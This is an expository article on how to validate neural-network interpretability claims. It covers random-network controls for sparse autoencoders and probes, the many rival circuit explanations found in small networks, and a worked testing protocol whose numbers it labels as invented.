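Heap and his colleagues compared sparse autoencoders trained on original and randomized Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They randomized the models in several ways, including replacing all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model explain them. To score each explanation, a language model used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones where the feature was active.

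Trained and random networks had similar scores in many settings. As a further control, the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The scoring method therefore detects structure, but this structure need not come from training.

A short calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose that a network's input is x = Dz, where z contains a few active concepts and each column of D is the direction for one concept. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

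Wx = (WD)z

The same few concepts are still active, but along new directions, so an autoencoder may be able to recover them. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They do not determine which effect explains the results in language models.

The explanations can still be true, since a feature in a random network may really respond to the word "earthquake". But a high average score doesn't show that the model learned something interesting. Heap and colleagues don't deny that autoencoders find more in trained models, and one of their measurements suggests that they do. In trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few.

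Earlier studies had found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Trenton Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that explanation scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones. Heap's team likewise found relatively low scores for randomized versions of the smaller models, but the gap was narrower in larger ones. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap's team replies that chess differs from language, where useful concepts tend to be rare in the input.

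*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the formula for p to probes, which are simple classifiers used to predict a property from a network's activity. Each experiment used 100 random networks.

| Property and model | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Every layer beat guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks |
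| Location of a named place (Pythia-160m) | The final layers did significantly better than networks with random layers but trained word embeddings |

The comparison measures what training added, so the other layers may still contain information about sentiment or grammar. Much of this information is already present in the words, and some remains after they pass through random layers.

Korznikov and his colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction stayed fixed at its random starting value. In a milder version, the direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that value. The restricted autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones on explanations (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

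The mild restriction leaves considerable room for learning, since a cosine of 0.8 allows 36% of a direction's squared length to be new. With completely fixed directions, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary autoencoders. An edit that changes nothing would score 0.5, so the fixed directions achieved at most about half of the ordinary autoencoders' gain over that baseline. But they matched ordinary autoencoders at detecting concepts in at least one comparison (both scored 0.70). Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a very large dictionary will contain some features that fit a concept by chance.

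Random weights are one of several possible controls. Randomizing a single block of layers tests what that block contributes, and shuffling the labels tests whether a probe can succeed without any real relationship. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends saying which control a study used, because each tests something different.

### When several explanations pass

A claim can pass every comparison with random networks even when other claims fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched small networks for such alternatives. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

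One unit can have two interpretations, depending on the threshold above which we count it as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the threshold is 0.5 and AND if it is 1.5. Both descriptions fit all the data, so a researcher who chooses the threshold afterward can defend either. Stating the threshold in advance, or predicting the activations themselves, prevents this.

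The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced this number, up to four tasks. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches in such small networks also find many incompatible explanations when the weights are random.

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts and controls behavior well enough for its purpose. For example, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results. Another possible reply is that XOR is a poor model of language because it has only four basic input combinations, while a language model's unit can face millions of different texts, which should rule out more rival explanations. The researchers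 accept that their networks differ greatly from language models but argue that someone has to show why the problem would disappear in larger networks. In practice, validating a claim about a single unit means naming the rival explanations and testing the unit on inputs for which their predictions differ.

### Have neuroscience's methods earned their authority?

Interpretability researchers who borrow from neuroscience assume that its methods work. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested several of these methods on a system that engineers already understood, a simulated microprocessor from an early video game console. The methods found real patterns but did not explain how the processor worked. Jonas and Kording treated three games as the processor's behaviors and removed transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, even though they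 performed simple operations that weren't specific to that game. Some also seemed tuned to the brightness of the screen, but this was little help in working out what they did.

Their study shows that selectivity and the effects of removal can both mislead, even with complete and accurate data. It preceded the experiments with synthesized images, so it isn't evidence against closed-loop tests.

Lindsay proposes testing analysis tools on artificial networks instead of a microprocessor, because the networks share more basic properties with brains. A researcher would apply a tool to a trained network, derive a new experiment from the result and run it. The result would get the lowest grade if nobody could interpret it, and the highest if the new experiment confirmed its predictions. For example, a tool might separate a network's activity into one part for the identity of handwritten digits and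 another for noise in the image. Removing the noise part should then improve recognition. To prevent selective reporting, researchers would decide in advance which tools and networks to test, and would publish every outcome.

One objection is that nobody knows the right explanation of a trained network. Lindsay considers this an advantage, since people who know the answer may let it guide their analysis. But systems with known answers can expose failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Korznikov's team built artificial data from 3,200 known features whose frequencies varied widely. Three of four types of autoencoder reconstructed about 71% of the variance, which would have looked like success if the features had been unknown, but they recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

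Held-out prediction, closed-loop tests and strong controls deserve trust because each can show a claim to be wrong. A method's use in neuroscience isn't enough reason to trust it.

### A worked protocol

Suppose researchers claim that a feature of a language model "activates on passages about earthquakes". The numbers in this example are invented. The claim is about what activates the feature, not its causal role. Before testing, the researchers state what activation level counts as active and what result would refute the claim at each step. They set aside a million ordinary passages that they didn't use to form the claim. A separate language model, which can't see the activations, rates whether each passage is about an earthquake. Its agreement with a second rater implies a ceiling of 0.90.

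The cheapest tests come first.

| Step | The claim fails if | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict activity on the million passages | The correlation is below 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 2. Compare with the words "earthquake" and "quake" | The words predict activity equally well or better | 0.45 for the words |
| 3. Present passages about floods and eruptions | More than 10% activate the feature | 6% |
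| 4. Generate earthquake passages without those words | Fewer than 60% activate the feature | 66% |
| 5. Check weak, moderate and strong activations separately | More than 25% of the passages at any level are about something else | Weak 42%, moderate 15%, strong 3% |

The claim fails at the fifth step because 125 of the 300 passages that weakly activate the feature are not about earthquakes. Most of the 125 describe landslides, so the researchers change the explanation to "passages about sudden movements of the ground". Because the old passages suggested the new wording, the researchers have to start again with another million passages. The new claim passes all five steps, with a correlation of 0.79.

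In the sixth step, the researchers search for counterexamples. They use gradients, from 100 starting points, to find fluent passages that strongly activate the feature. The claim fails if more than five of the resulting passages have nothing to do with moving ground. The search finds two, so the claim passes this test.

Next, the researchers randomize the network's weights 20 times and train an autoencoder on each version. From each autoencoder, they use separate passages to select the feature that best matches the explanation, since they also selected the original feature from thousands. They then score the selected features on the final set. If any scores 0.79 or more, the researchers can't say that the original feature reflects something the model learned, although their description of its activity may still be right. The best random feature scores 0.47, only slightly better than the word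 list, so p is 1/21.

For replication, they train five new autoencoders on the original model. They have decided that at least three must contain a feature whose activity correlates above 0.70 with the original feature's on new passages, and four do. They also test the original feature on forum posts. A correlation below 0.50 there would limit the claim to the kind of text they first used, but the correlation is 0.58.

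Finally, they compare the feature with all the others in its autoencoder. Two others predict sudden movements of the ground almost as well, so the researchers can call it a feature for that concept, but not the only one.

If researchers put 1,000 features through the same protocol and publish the successes, about 48 would beat all 20 random versions by chance, even if the trained network were no better than the random ones. The usual correction for 1,000 tests would require 19,999 random networks for each feature. It is more practical to put 1,000 features from random networks through the other steps too. If 300 features from the trained network pass and 30 from the random networks do, random weights alone would account for about a tenth of the trained network's successes.
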